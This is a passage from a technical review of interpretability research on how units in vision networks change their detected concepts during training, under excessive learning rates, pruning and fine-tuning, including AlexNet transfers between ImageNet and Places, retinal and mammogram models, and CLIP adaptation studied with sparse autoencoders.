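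Their proof concerns two states of the same network, whereas the reversion test combines two versions of a network that can be 186 epochs apart. Suppose all activations in a layer doubled between the two checkpoints while every unit still detected the same thing. Restoring a quarter of the old maps would make those units' activations half as strong as the ones the next layer was trained on, and accuracy could fall although no concept had changed. Another reason for caution is a finding, cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), that estimates from swapped activations include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original activations and the replacements.

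The ranking of the four groups is more credible than the size of any one drop. Each group has the same number of units from the same layers, so much of the disruption caused by mixing should be common to all four, but not all of it. Units that didn't change go into the lowest group, and reverting them does nothing, which makes that group's drop smaller.

ConceptEvo would be easier to interpret with a control for the disruption caused by mixing checkpoints. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) moved activations between checkpoints of a language model to see where the model stores the carried digit in arithmetic. It also transferred activations for the identical input to measure the disruption from crossing checkpoints alone, and measured every effect relative to that baseline. For ConceptEvo, one could revert a group of units whose top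 images had stayed the same, since any loss of accuracy there would mostly come from the mixing.

Another option, called model stitching, is to exchange whole layers, which keeps the units within a layer consistent with each other. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used it on two language models that had become worse at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The results suggested that the change came from the early layers. Stitching can trace a change to a range of layers but not to a single unit.

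Good accuracy after stitching also doesn't prove that the two halves represent images alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected small ResNets with a trained convolution and reached high accuracy even when they fed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect the connecting layer learns some other representation that happens to work.

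### Removing units at several checkpoints

Removing a unit at each checkpoint separately and comparing the damage avoids mixing checkpoints. Zeroing a unit also produces unnatural states, but the remaining activations all come from one network.

Ranadive and colleagues removed groups of units from ten ResNet-50s at different epochs, starting with the most class-selective units, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. In the first and third of the four groups of layers, removing selective units did more harm in the early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the second group. Random removals did about the same damage throughout. A unit can therefore still favor one class late in training, when the network no longer depends on it much.

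In those layers, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage throughout training. Most published unit histories come from this last group.

Predictions can also stay the same while the units behind them change. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. At each checkpoint, Wilam listed the 5% of units that responded most strongly to each element. For 16 elements, the grammar largely determines what comes next at certain points, so Wilam could measure how well the model predicted it.

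Those predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the lists of units kept changing to the end. At three checkpoints, Wilam removed the listed units and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random ones:

| Training text processed | Extra loss from removing the current units |
|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 0.06 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.25 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 |

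An extra loss of 0.40 means the probability of the correct token falls by about a third. The model came to rely more on the units that were current at each point in training. When Wilam instead removed the units on the 84-billion-token list from the model at the end of training, the extra loss was 0.14, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so those units may have mattered no more than random units.

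Wilam also measured every list twice, with different prompts, to see how much it would vary without any training. The two versions overlapped by 84%, and the lists changed by much more than this difference during training. So units do join and leave the lists without any visible effect on these predictions. Of the units that left a list between neighboring checkpoints, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar units that had also been off the list.

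Image networks may reshuffle their units less than OpenCoder does, because they usually finish training with very small steps, while OpenCoder's learning rate stayed constant for nearly the whole run. On a side branch where the learning rate fell, the lists changed more slowly for all 169 elements, although the training data changed at the same time. Still, the OpenCoder result is a good reason not to assume that a switch such as Gosling to Beckham in Sparse CLIP affected the model's performance.

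### When the learning rate is too high

A learning rate that is too high can destroy detectors. Park and colleagues trained three networks at 5 to 33 times the recommended learning rates and used differential entropy to measure how widely the units spread out on the ConceptEvo map. Differential entropy rises by 0.69 whenever all distances double and becomes negative when the units are tightly bunched.

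| Network | Learning rate (recommended) | Concept diversity (epoch) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, trained normally | 0.01 (0.01) | 1.10 (0), 1.90 (5), 2.06 (21), 2.09 (207) |
| VGG16 | 0.05 (0.01) | 1.89 (3), 1.48 (12), −1.80 (13), −1.80 (14) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 (0.004) | 1.83 (13), 1.64 (14), 1.59 (15), 1.52 (16) |
| InceptionV3 | 1.5 (0.045) | 1.82 (4), 1.32 (70), 1.54 (71), 1.80 (100) |

VGG16's diversity collapsed from 1.48 to −1.80 in a single epoch. If the cloud of units kept its shape, it shrank about 27-fold. Almost all units in the last convolutional layer then responded mainly to backgrounds, and 40 more epochs of training didn't bring the lost concepts back. In ConvNeXt, over 30% of the units in its last convolutional layer became background detectors.

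InceptionV3 lost accuracy and diversity too, but both recovered. Park and colleagues think the model recovered because many concepts remained at epoch 70. They suggest using diversity to decide whether to stop a failing run. They also report that the first signs of trouble in VGG16 appeared before its accuracy reached zero.

The published numbers don't yet support a diversity cutoff for stopping training. InceptionV3 recovered after its diversity fell to a low of 1.32. VGG16 still had 1.48 one epoch before it collapsed, and ConvNeXt, which Park and colleagues consider unlikely to recover, had 1.52. A cutoff that stopped either of those runs in time would also have stopped InceptionV3. The rate of decline might be a better warning, but three failed runs are too few to tell. The measurements also come from a map reduced to two dimensions, which distorts distances. The map was reduced because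 the calculation gave infinite values for some vectors with more dimensions.

Khan and colleagues saw a less dramatic failure in a ResNet-18 that they trained on Places365 with a constant high learning rate. It reached only 3% accuracy, and its units never spread out much. Its anchor distance, which is smaller when units are more diverse, ended at 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the normally trained network.

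### Do concepts change more slowly in overfitted networks?

An overfitted network does well on its training images and much worse on new ones. Park and colleagues produced two such networks by training VGG16 without dropout and ConvNeXt without weight decay, which keeps weights small. By epoch 30, VGG16 classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 37% of the test images. By epoch 32, ConvNeXt reached 94% on training images and 57% on test images.

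They then measured how far the average unit moved on the map while training accuracy rose from about 25% to 50%, and from about 50% to 75%. The distances are in units of 0.0001:

| Network | 25% to 50% | 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, well trained | 2.08 | 2.90 |
| VGG16, overfitted | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| ConvNeXt, well trained | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| ConvNeXt, overfitted | 1.48 | 1.27 |

Park and colleagues conclude that concepts evolve more slowly in overfitted networks. But the differences in ConvNeXt are under 1% and about 5%, and two ordinary training runs that start from different random weights might differ by as much. The only large difference is 39%, in the second VGG16 interval.

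"Slowly" is also a confusing word here, because the distances are measured per step in accuracy, not per epoch. The well-trained VGG16 took 186 epochs to go from about 50% to 75% accuracy. The overfitted one had reached 99% by epoch 30, so it covered the same interval in fewer than 30 epochs, and its units moved more than three times as far per epoch. It is more accurate to say that the overfitted VGG16 gained accuracy on its training images with less change in its units, as one might expect if it was partly memorizing those images.

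### Training a network to have diverse units

If failed networks have bunched units, perhaps forcing units apart would make a good network better. Khan and colleagues tried this by adding the anchor distance d to the loss:

L = L<sub>standard</sub> + β × d

Gradient descent then lowers both terms, and β, which they set to 1, determines how much the second term counts. The scores behind d must change smoothly with the weights for this to work. IoU doesn't, because a pixel is either in the active region or outside it, so they used a smooth score from the CLIP-Dissect family. They computed d on each batch of training images because running all of Broden at every step would take too long.

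The results on Places365, for the last group of convolutional layers, were mixed:

| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable units | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.48 ± 0.13% | 106 ± 4 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, with diversity term | 48.33 ± 0.08% | 148 ± 7 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.12 ± 0.44% | 544 ± 41 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, with diversity term | 49.32 ± 0.02% | 361 ± 16 | 0.27 |

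With Khan and colleagues' method, ResNet-18 improved on every measure. ResNet-50's accuracy rose by less than the variation between standard runs, and the network lost a third of its interpretable units. Khan and colleagues write that their method increases accuracy and interpretability, but interpretability increased only in the smaller network.

The lower anchor distances are expected because the networks were trained to reduce them. Only the unit closest to each concept counts, so a layer can score well even if many of its other units don't clearly match any concept. This may have happened in ResNet-50.

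Even the gain in ResNet-18 may not come from diversity. The added term uses CLIP's scores for how well each concept fits each training image, and the network may have benefited from this extra information instead. Training a network to match CLIP's scores without rewarding diversity would test this.

### Interpretable units without trained weights

Khan and colleagues also found that units can become interpretable when the only change to their random starting weights is that some of them become zero. They used a pruning method from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task nearly as well by itself. The procedure, which they applied to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, has three steps:

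1. Train the network for 160 epochs.
2. Set the 40% of weights with the smallest values (ignoring their sign) permanently to zero.
3. Return all the other weights to their random starting values, and begin again.

If each round of pruning removes 40% of the remaining weights, fewer than 2% are left after eight rounds. The network still reached 91.18% accuracy when trained, compared with 94.32% before pruning.

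Khan and colleagues labelled the units right after the third step, before retraining the remaining weights. The number of interpretable units in the last group of layers grew as pruning went on. Some units that matched no concept after the first round detected simple concepts, mostly colors, by the fourth. The number of texture units fell.

These weights are untrained, but the choice of which to keep depends on training. A weight that is near zero after 160 epochs probably wasn't useful, and deleting it in advance makes part of the change that training would have made. Khan and colleagues favor this explanation and cite earlier research that reached a similar conclusion about pruning.

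A random unit with only a few connections left computes something simpler than one with thousands, and may respond to a color for that reason alone. La Rosa and colleagues also found that dissection gives color labels to units in untrained networks, although Khan and colleagues used a different labelling method. Deleting the same number of weights at random would test this explanation. If just as many color detectors appeared, then the choice of which weights to delete would not be what produces them.

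## What fine-tuning between ImageNet and Places does to units

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens to units that already detect concepts when a network is fine-tuned on new classes. They took two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, fine-tuned each on the other's dataset, and dissected conv5 at successive checkpoints. In both directions, slightly more than half of the 256 units kept their concept. The team judged that most of the units that changed ended with a concept that resembled the old one in some way.

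### Detector counts and accuracy

When the network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places, its number of unique object detectors first dropped and then kept rising. When the network trained on Places was fine-tuned on ImageNet, the number fell slowly. Both networks eventually moved toward what ordinary training on the new dataset produces, since AlexNet had detectors for 21 objects when trained on ImageNet and 40 when trained on Places.

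Duplicate detectors may explain part of this. An ImageNet network has many dog detectors, which together count as one unique detector. If three of them become the layer's first detectors for horses, cows and waterfalls, the number of unique detectors rises by three, as long as at least one dog detector remains. In the other direction, if the layer's only detectors for sofas, lamps and doors become dog detectors, the layer loses three concepts and gains at most one.

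Zhou and colleagues don't explain the early drop. One possible cause is the new output layer, which starts with random weights. The gradient that updates conv5 passes back through this layer, so at first it carries little information about which patterns help to recognize scenes. The 0.04 cutoff could also be responsible, because a unit halfway between detecting dogs and detecting horses may overlap too little with either to count as a detector. One could test these explanations by training the output layer alone before letting the other layers change. If the drop disappeared, the random output layer would probably be the cause.

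Fine-tuning converged faster than training from scratch and reached almost the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the network reusing its features. The speed comparison is rough because their training-from-scratch curve comes from Places205, while the fine-tuning plots are labeled Places365, which has more classes and fewer images.

The nearly equal accuracy probably depends on the size of Places. With 1.6 million images or more, a network can learn good conv5 units from random weights. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, trained AlexNets on SUN, a scene dataset with 397 classes, using about 54,000 training images:

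| Training on SUN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From random weights | 35.7% |
| From ImageNet weights, changing only the fully connected layers | 51.6% |
| From ImageNet weights, changing all layers | 52.2% |

In the second row, the network kept its ImageNet units unchanged and came within 0.6 points of full fine-tuning. So an AlexNet can recognize scenes fairly well without turning its dog detectors into waterfall detectors. Places has about thirty times as many images, so changing conv5 may help more there, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the dissected networks.

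### How many units kept their concept

These are the counts for conv5:

| | ImageNet to Places | Places to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their concept | 139 (54%) | 135 (53%) |
| Changed | 117 (46%) | 121 (47%) |

The difference of four units is too small to mean anything. The direction of fine-tuning clearly affects which concepts the units end up detecting, but there is no sign that it affects how many units change.

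The counts include every unit in the layer, and most of those units were not object detectors. Before fine-tuning, the ImageNet network had 49 object detectors and the Places network had 81. Even if all of them kept their concepts, at least 90 of the 139 units in the first column and at least 54 of the 135 in the second were not object detectors. Some of these units detected colors, textures, parts or scenes. Others probably had a top label that scored below 0.04, because dissection always finds a best-scoring concept, even if the fit is poor.

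Such weak units could distort the counts in either direction. Near-ties between poor labels would add false changes, while default color labels would make some units match even though they never detected that color. Zhou and colleagues don't give a count restricted to units that passed the cutoff before fine-tuning, which would be much easier to interpret.

They also report neither of the two controls this comparison needs: the agreement expected by chance and the number of labels that would change if the original training continued.

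Chance is the smaller problem. Shuffling the final labels among the units would give an expected share of matches no higher than the share of the most common final label. For that to reach 54%, one label would have to cover at least 139 of the 256 units. In the original Places network, 81 object detectors covered 40 objects, so at most 42 of them could share a label. At least 97 of the other 175 units would then need that label too, which is very unlikely. Most of the units that kept their label therefore did so because of what they had already learned.

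The lack of a control network that simply kept training on ImageNet is more serious, because some of the 117 units might have changed labels with that training alone. Zhou and colleagues also don't report the fine-tuning learning rate, which a new control run would have to match.

Resampling the probe images at the start and end of the run, using the method of Yan and colleagues, would also help separate clear changes from near-ties.

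### What the changed units turned into

Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between old and new concept | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 40% |
| Texture | 31 | 26% |
| Color | 18 | 15% |
| Type of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear pattern | 8 | 7% |

They traced several units in more detail. An earlier workshop version by Zhou and colleagues contributes the unit that began with green, whose number it doesn't give:

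| Unit | Fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ImageNet to Places | white dog | waterfall |
| 136 | ImageNet to Places | dog | horse |
| 144 | ImageNet to Places | dog | cow |
| no number | ImageNet to Places | green | baseball field |
| 132 | Places to ImageNet | hair | dog |

Unit 15's label was "white" and then "crystalline" before it settled on "waterfall". Unit 132 switched from hair to dogs early in fine-tuning. Several other units that detected different things in the Places network also came to detect dogs or parts of dogs, such as ears and heads, after training on ImageNet.

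Most of these pairs make intuitive sense. White dogs and waterfalls are both pale with a fine texture, and horses and cows have four legs and fur, like dogs. But it is easy to find a resemblance between two pictures after the fact. Zhou and colleagues write that they based the types on how similar the concepts were before and after fine-tuning. They don't say who judged the similarity, whether that person compared words or images, or whether that person knew which concepts were paired. They also don't break down the 121 units that changed in the other direction.

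According to the table, 109 of 117 units (93%) kept some similarity. To know whether that is a lot, we would need the figure for unrelated units. Suppose that two random units had a 30% chance of sharing a shape, 25% a texture, 25% a color and 10% a type of object, independently of each other. The chance that they shared at least one of these would be

1 − 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.65

With these invented numbers, about two thirds of random pairs would count as similar, so the real excess over chance might be much smaller than 93% suggests. One could measure this excess by showing raters a unit's images from before fine-tuning next to images from after fine-tuning, either for the same unit or a different one, without telling them which.

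The ranking of the types is also uncertain. Each unit is given only one type, but many could fit several. Unit 15, for example, kept both a color and a texture. Shape comes first in the table, but Zhou and colleagues mention colors and textures when they describe the similarities in general terms.

The examples may come from more than one run. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, shows units 8 and 52 for the first direction and units 35 and 103 for the second, and none of these numbers match the units in the journal paper. If there were several runs, it would be useful to know how much the counts varied between them, but the published counts come with no range.

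### How a dog detector could become a waterfall detector

The new classes determine which detectors are useful. In ImageNet, 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a network that can't tell breeds apart will make many mistakes. Detectors for fur, ears and muzzles reduce those mistakes, which may be why so many units came to detect dogs. For Places, a dog's breed is almost never relevant. Detectors for horses and cows are more useful because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, these animals often appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals.

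This explains why the layer gains horse detectors, but not why a particular dog detector becomes one. For that, we need to look at how gradient descent changes a unit's weights:

change in weight = −η × Σ g(p) × input(p)

Here η is the learning rate, input(p) is the value that the weight multiplies at position p, and g(p) is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's activation there. The sum covers only positions where the unit is active, so only images that already activate a dog detector can change its weights. The same holds for the road detectors that became car and airplane detectors.

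Take an invented unit that adds up the evidence for three features, each multiplied by a weight, and subtracts 1. If the result is negative, its activation is zero. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights like this:

| Feature | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fine streaks | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Snout | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The unit then responds to three image patches as follows:

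| Patch | White | Streaks | Snout | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dog | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| Waterfall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Red sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before fine-tuning, the unit responds most strongly to white dogs and weakly to waterfalls. Places has a waterfall class, so if a stronger response helps the network recognize waterfalls, training on each waterfall photograph raises the unit's weights for white and for streaks. The snout weight doesn't change, because the photograph contains no snout. That weight can fall when something snout-like, perhaps a rock, activates the unit in a scene where a response is unhelpful. Sofas never activate the unit, so training on sofa photographs can't directly turn it into a sofa detector, even if one would be useful.

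This account fits the history of unit 15. As a unit like this one loses its preference for snouts, its strongest responses depend less on dogs and more on pale, finely textured surfaces. Dissection might then label it "white" or "crystalline" until waterfalls are clearly the best match.

The example also shows how a new label can exaggerate a change. The unit's response to white dogs fell by only 11%, but waterfalls now activate it more strongly, so they would dominate the top 0.5% of its activations. The unit is better described as having changed from a detector for white dogs to a detector for white, streaky things, including many white dogs. A researcher who saw only the labels would conclude that a dog detector had become a waterfall detector. Dissection produces an IoU for every concept, so one could check this by plotting unit 15's score for "dog" over the whole run.

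When a unit stops responding to dogs, the network may still encode information about them. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) examined networks that learn several tasks in sequence, using sparse autoencoders to define the concepts of an earlier task. After training on later tasks, a linear readout could still recover much of the information about concepts that seemed lost. It is unknown whether the same is true of dogs in the AlexNet fine-tuned on Places, but it would be simple to test.

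The learning rate also affects how units change. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned at a rate of 0.001, a tenth of the initial rate for ImageNet training, to avoid destroying what the network had already learned. With small steps, a unit is more likely to shift to a similar pattern than to an unrelated one, and it may not change at all. When Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet on PASCAL, a small object-detection dataset, the units' class selectivity changed significantly only in the first two fully connected layers and hardly changed in conv5.

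### The same starting unit can end in different places

If a unit moved to the nearest useful pattern, fine-tuning the same network twice should turn it into roughly the same detector both times. Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) provide a test of this in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*. They took InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 80,000 artworks labelled with 25 styles, twice for each of five training settings. The two runs in each setting differed only in the random weights of the new output layer and the order of the images.

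One unit in the middle of the network came to respond to quite different images from run to run. After one run, the artworks that activated it most all showed buildings. After a second run with the same settings, they were a mixture of colorful flowers and buildings. In a run with other settings, the unit responded only to black-and-white images. Chance can therefore have a large effect on what a unit responds to, even when the starting weights and the new classes are identical.

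The weights show a similar pattern. After one run, their average distance per layer was 1.26 from the ImageNet weights and 1.23 from the weights of a second run with the same settings. The distance between the two runs would be zero if they had made the same changes, and about 1.78 (1.26 × √2) if they had each moved 1.26 in unrelated directions. The actual value lies in between, so the runs seem to have shared some changes, while others depended on chance.

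There is also good evidence that units keep part of what they detected before. Gonthier and colleagues measured the overlap between the 100 artworks that activated each unit most strongly before fine-tuning and the 100 that did so afterwards. Two random sets of 100 from the roughly 70,000 training images would share 0.14 images on average. For a unit that detected arches before fine-tuning and larger arches afterwards, the two sets shared 46. This measure doesn't need concept labels and has an obvious chance level, so it avoids two of the problems with the AlexNet counts. The overlap was smaller in deeper layers, where the units changed more.

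The influence of the new classes was easier to see in the layers near the output. One unit came to respond mostly to Japanese ukiyo-e prints, and another to Renaissance paintings from several closely related styles. After fine-tuning, the images that most activated a unit in these layers tended to come from fewer classes.

A new detector can form without a similar starting pattern. In another experiment, Gonthier and colleagues kept the ImageNet weights only in the lower layers and gave all the higher layers random weights. Detectors for drapery and checkerboards still appeared in the middle layers, but the network was less accurate, at 50.4% compared with 55.2% when all layers started from ImageNet weights.

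### From animal faces to human faces

In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) followed units of InceptionV1 while fine-tuning it on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At several points in training, they generated an image for each unit that activated it as strongly as possible.

Some detectors for parts of animal faces became detectors for parts of human faces with only subtle adjustments, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues saw with dogs, horses and cows. In the generated images, a unit's pattern repeats at a regular interval, from 4 pixels for some units to about 120 for others. This interval was usually stable during fine-tuning, so a unit that detected something small before tended to detect something small afterwards.

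But Szabó and colleagues rarely found patterns resembling most of these face patterns in the higher layers before fine-tuning, and they conclude that the network learned them from the new photographs. Typical facial features appeared after only 100 to 600 images, or 10 to 60 iterations. If AlexNet's units change as fast, the first checkpoints after fine-tuning starts need to be very close together to capture intermediate stages such as "white" and "crystalline".

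Szabó and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on small datasets. On one with 31 breeds of dogs and cats, many units in the higher layers produced indistinguishable images. Similarly, several AlexNet units switched to detecting dogs after fine-tuning on ImageNet, although Szabó and colleagues attribute the repetition to the small size of their datasets, and ImageNet is large.

All of these observations rely on people looking at pictures. Szabó and colleagues warn that people easily make up stories about ambiguous images, and they encourage readers to browse the full collection of about 30,000 images. The warning also applies to the similarity types for AlexNet.

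### Later architectures

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-way experiment between ImageNet and Places on a later architecture, dissecting the network at each checkpoint. The results might well differ. ResNets, for example, use batch normalization, which reduced the number of detectors when Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet.

The most closely related experiment did not use concept labels. Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 from ImageNet to three datasets, one with 15 types of scene and the other two with animals and fruit. After every epoch, they compared each layer's activation maps with those of the original network. When the new images were unlike those in ImageNet, the maps became less similar to the originals even in the early epochs. The finding that units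 change during fine-tuning therefore extends to three newer networks, but a changed activation map doesn't show whether a unit has a new concept or a stronger response to the old one.

Other experiments also used concept labels but fine-tuned on different datasets. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on photographs of retinas, and Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, fine-tuned three vision transformers on photographs of 200 bird species. Using CLIP-Dissect, Dorszewski and colleagues found that the later layers generally had fewer distinct concepts after fine-tuning. This drop resembles the slow decline from Places to ImageNet, although they compared totals for each layer and didn't follow individual units.

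The three transformers changed by very different amounts. CLIP's last layers shifted strongly toward animals, plants and other natural things, and it reached 80% accuracy on the birds. DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million images without labels, kept almost the same mix of concepts and reached 87%. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 changed less because it was already good at telling birds apart. The share of units that keep their concept may therefore depend heavily on what the network learned in its first training run, so the AlexNet figure of just over half may not be typical of fine-tuning in general.

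## Fine-tuning on medical images and adapting CLIP

Slightly more than half of AlexNet's conv5 units kept their concept when training switched between ImageNet and Places, which both consist of everyday photographs. Medical images are a harder test of whether units keep their concepts, because a photograph of a retina contains no dogs, rooms or roads. CLIP is a different test because people often adapt it to a new task while leaving nearly all of its weights unchanged.

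### Everyday labels for retinal photographs

Khan and colleagues took a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, gave it a new output layer, and fine-tuned it to grade diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. It reached 72.77% accuracy. They labelled the units in the last group of convolutional layers with CLIP-Dissect, using probe images and concept names from Broden.

Before fine-tuning, the units responded to a wide variety of objects. During fine-tuning, the number of interpretable object and scene units fell, while the numbers of texture and material units held steady or grew. By the last epoch shown, textures made up most of the interpretable units. The average distance between units on the concept map fell from 0.735 to 0.726.

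Khan and colleagues take the smaller distance as confirmation that the units became less separated. But it shrank by only 1.2%, and they report a single run, so it's hard to know whether a second run would show the same decrease. An average over all pairs can also stay nearly constant while many units move, if some move apart and others move closer together.

The shift toward textures makes sense medically. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that small red dots on the retina are a sign of diabetic retinopathy, and that doctors look for small local variations in tissue rather than one central object. Units that detect whole objects, such as buses, are therefore of little use for grading retinal photographs.

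The labels don't show what the units detect in a retina, though. Broden has no retinal photographs, so each label describes only the everyday images a unit responds to. A unit that detected those red dots very well might respond most strongly to spotted fabric and receive a texture label, but so might a unit that responded to any speckled surface and was useless for diagnosis. The drop in object units is easier to interpret, because it shows that fewer units respond clearly to everyday objects.

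Labels based on medical images would be more informative. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a vision-language model labels each feature with a description based on the medical images that activate it most and the data attached to those images. Applying this method to the ResNet-34 at each epoch would show whether its "texture" units had become lesion detectors.

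### Unchanged units are not always reused

Khan and colleagues had no network that learned the retinal task from random weights. Raghu and colleagues did, in a larger experiment with about 200,000 retinal photographs. They trained several networks from random weights and from ImageNet weights, and then repeated this with only 5,000 photographs. These are the AUC scores for identifying patients who need a specialist:

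| Network | Random start | ImageNet start | Random start, 5,000 images | ImageNet start, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (23.6 million weights) | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| CBR-LargeT, a simpler network (8.5 million) | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |

With plenty of images, the ImageNet weights made almost no difference. When images were scarce, they helped ResNet-50, but the smaller network still gained very little.

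Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer before and after training by looking for combinations of units in one version that correlate with combinations in the other. Large networks changed surprisingly little, especially in their lowest layers, even when they started from random weights. Networks that started from ImageNet weights stayed clearly closer to their starting point than those that started from random weights only in the lowest two layers (or groups of layers, in ResNet-50). Raghu and colleagues conclude that meaningful reuse of features is mostly restricted to those layers.

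This affects how to interpret any count of units that keep their concept. A random unit, which has no useful feature to preserve, can stay nearly the same because the network has more units than it needs and can learn the task without changing that one. Some of the AlexNet units may have kept their labels for the same reason. To show that unchanged units are reused, one also has to check whether they help with the new task, for example by removing them.

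Fast convergence during fine-tuning doesn't prove that a network is reusing pretrained features either. Zhou and colleagues attributed AlexNet's fast convergence to reused features, but Raghu and colleagues found that networks also converged much faster when they received only the scale of the pretrained weights (how large they typically are) without the features themselves.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) revisited the question from *Transfusion* in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, varying the amount of data, the type of network and how much the medical images differed from ImageNet. They found that starting from ImageNet helps in most cases and that feature reuse plays an important role. This partly agrees with *Transfusion*, in which ResNet-50 also benefited from starting with ImageNet when it had only 5,000 medical images.

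### Sparse features before and after fine-tuning on mammograms

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) used findings already marked on mammograms instead of everyday labels. The network was Mammo-CLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on mammograms and radiology reports. This training included many mammograms, so fine-tuning changed the type of image much less than moving from ImageNet to retinal images does.

Nakka compared two versions of Mammo-CLIP on about 20,000 images from 5,000 patients. In the first, the image network stayed frozen and only a new classification layer was trained to recognize suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits) or masses. In the second, the whole image network was trained too. A sparse autoencoder represented the 2,048 activations at each position of the last layer as a few active features out of 16,384.

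To see whether features responded to the right place, Nakka took the ten most active features for each finding, drew boxes around the strongest 5% of each feature's activations, and compared them with the marked regions. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the marked region reached 0.25. The localization scores below are averages over the ten features, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Frozen image network | Fine-tuned image network |
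|---|---|---|
| AUC, calcification | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| AUC, mass | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| Localization, calcification | 0.033 | 0.107 |
| Localization, mass | 0.028 | 0.168 |

(The AUC values come from runs that used the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations, which lowered the AUC by less than 2%.)

Nakka writes that localization was consistently better after fine-tuning, but only some features contributed to the improvement. Of the ten mass features in the fine-tuned network, four scored about 0.3 and three scored zero. Feature 13867 became the strongest signal for calcification. Feature 15699 responded to a background region and was active both before and after fine-tuning, whether or not there was a calcification.

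The comparison may exaggerate how much the features improved. To save computing time, Nakka trained only one autoencoder, on the network fine-tuned for calcifications, and reused it for everything else, so its features describe that network best. If the frozen network represented calcifications along a direction that the fine-tuned network no longer uses, the autoencoder may have no feature for it, and the comparison would underrate the frozen network. The small loss in AUC shows that the reconstruction keeps most of the information needed for the task, but not that each feature suits both networks. Training a second autoencoder on the frozen network and repeating the comparison would show how large this bias is.

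### New concepts or new links to classes

To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with a text vector for each class name and picks the closest class. Adapting CLIP to a new task could improve accuracy by teaching the image network to detect concepts it had missed, or by changing how much the concepts it already detects count toward each class.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. They studied MaPLe, a prompt-based adaptation method that freezes all of CLIP's weights and trains a few extra input vectors. These vectors pass through the image and text networks alongside the image patches and words. For each dataset, MaPLe was trained on half of the classes, with a few photographs per class.

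Their autoencoder, PatchSAE, has a dictionary of 49,152 features and takes its input from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image network. It processes each patch of a photograph separately, so it can show where a feature is active. They trained it on ImageNet photographs with the original CLIP, then applied it to CLIP with and without MaPLe's extra inputs.

For every class, they counted how many patches activated each feature. They then looked for features that were highly active in both networks, those that dropped out of the top group, and those that entered it. (To count as new, a feature had to rise from below roughly the top 100 to the top 50.) Here are five of the 11 datasets, with the average number of features per class:

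| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | High in both | Dropped out | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.6% | 97.5% | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

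Accuracy on flowers rose by 32 points with almost no new features. In a second test, Lim and colleagues kept only the most active features for each class and set the rest to zero. MaPLe was consistently more accurate than CLIP with the same number of features, so it used them better.

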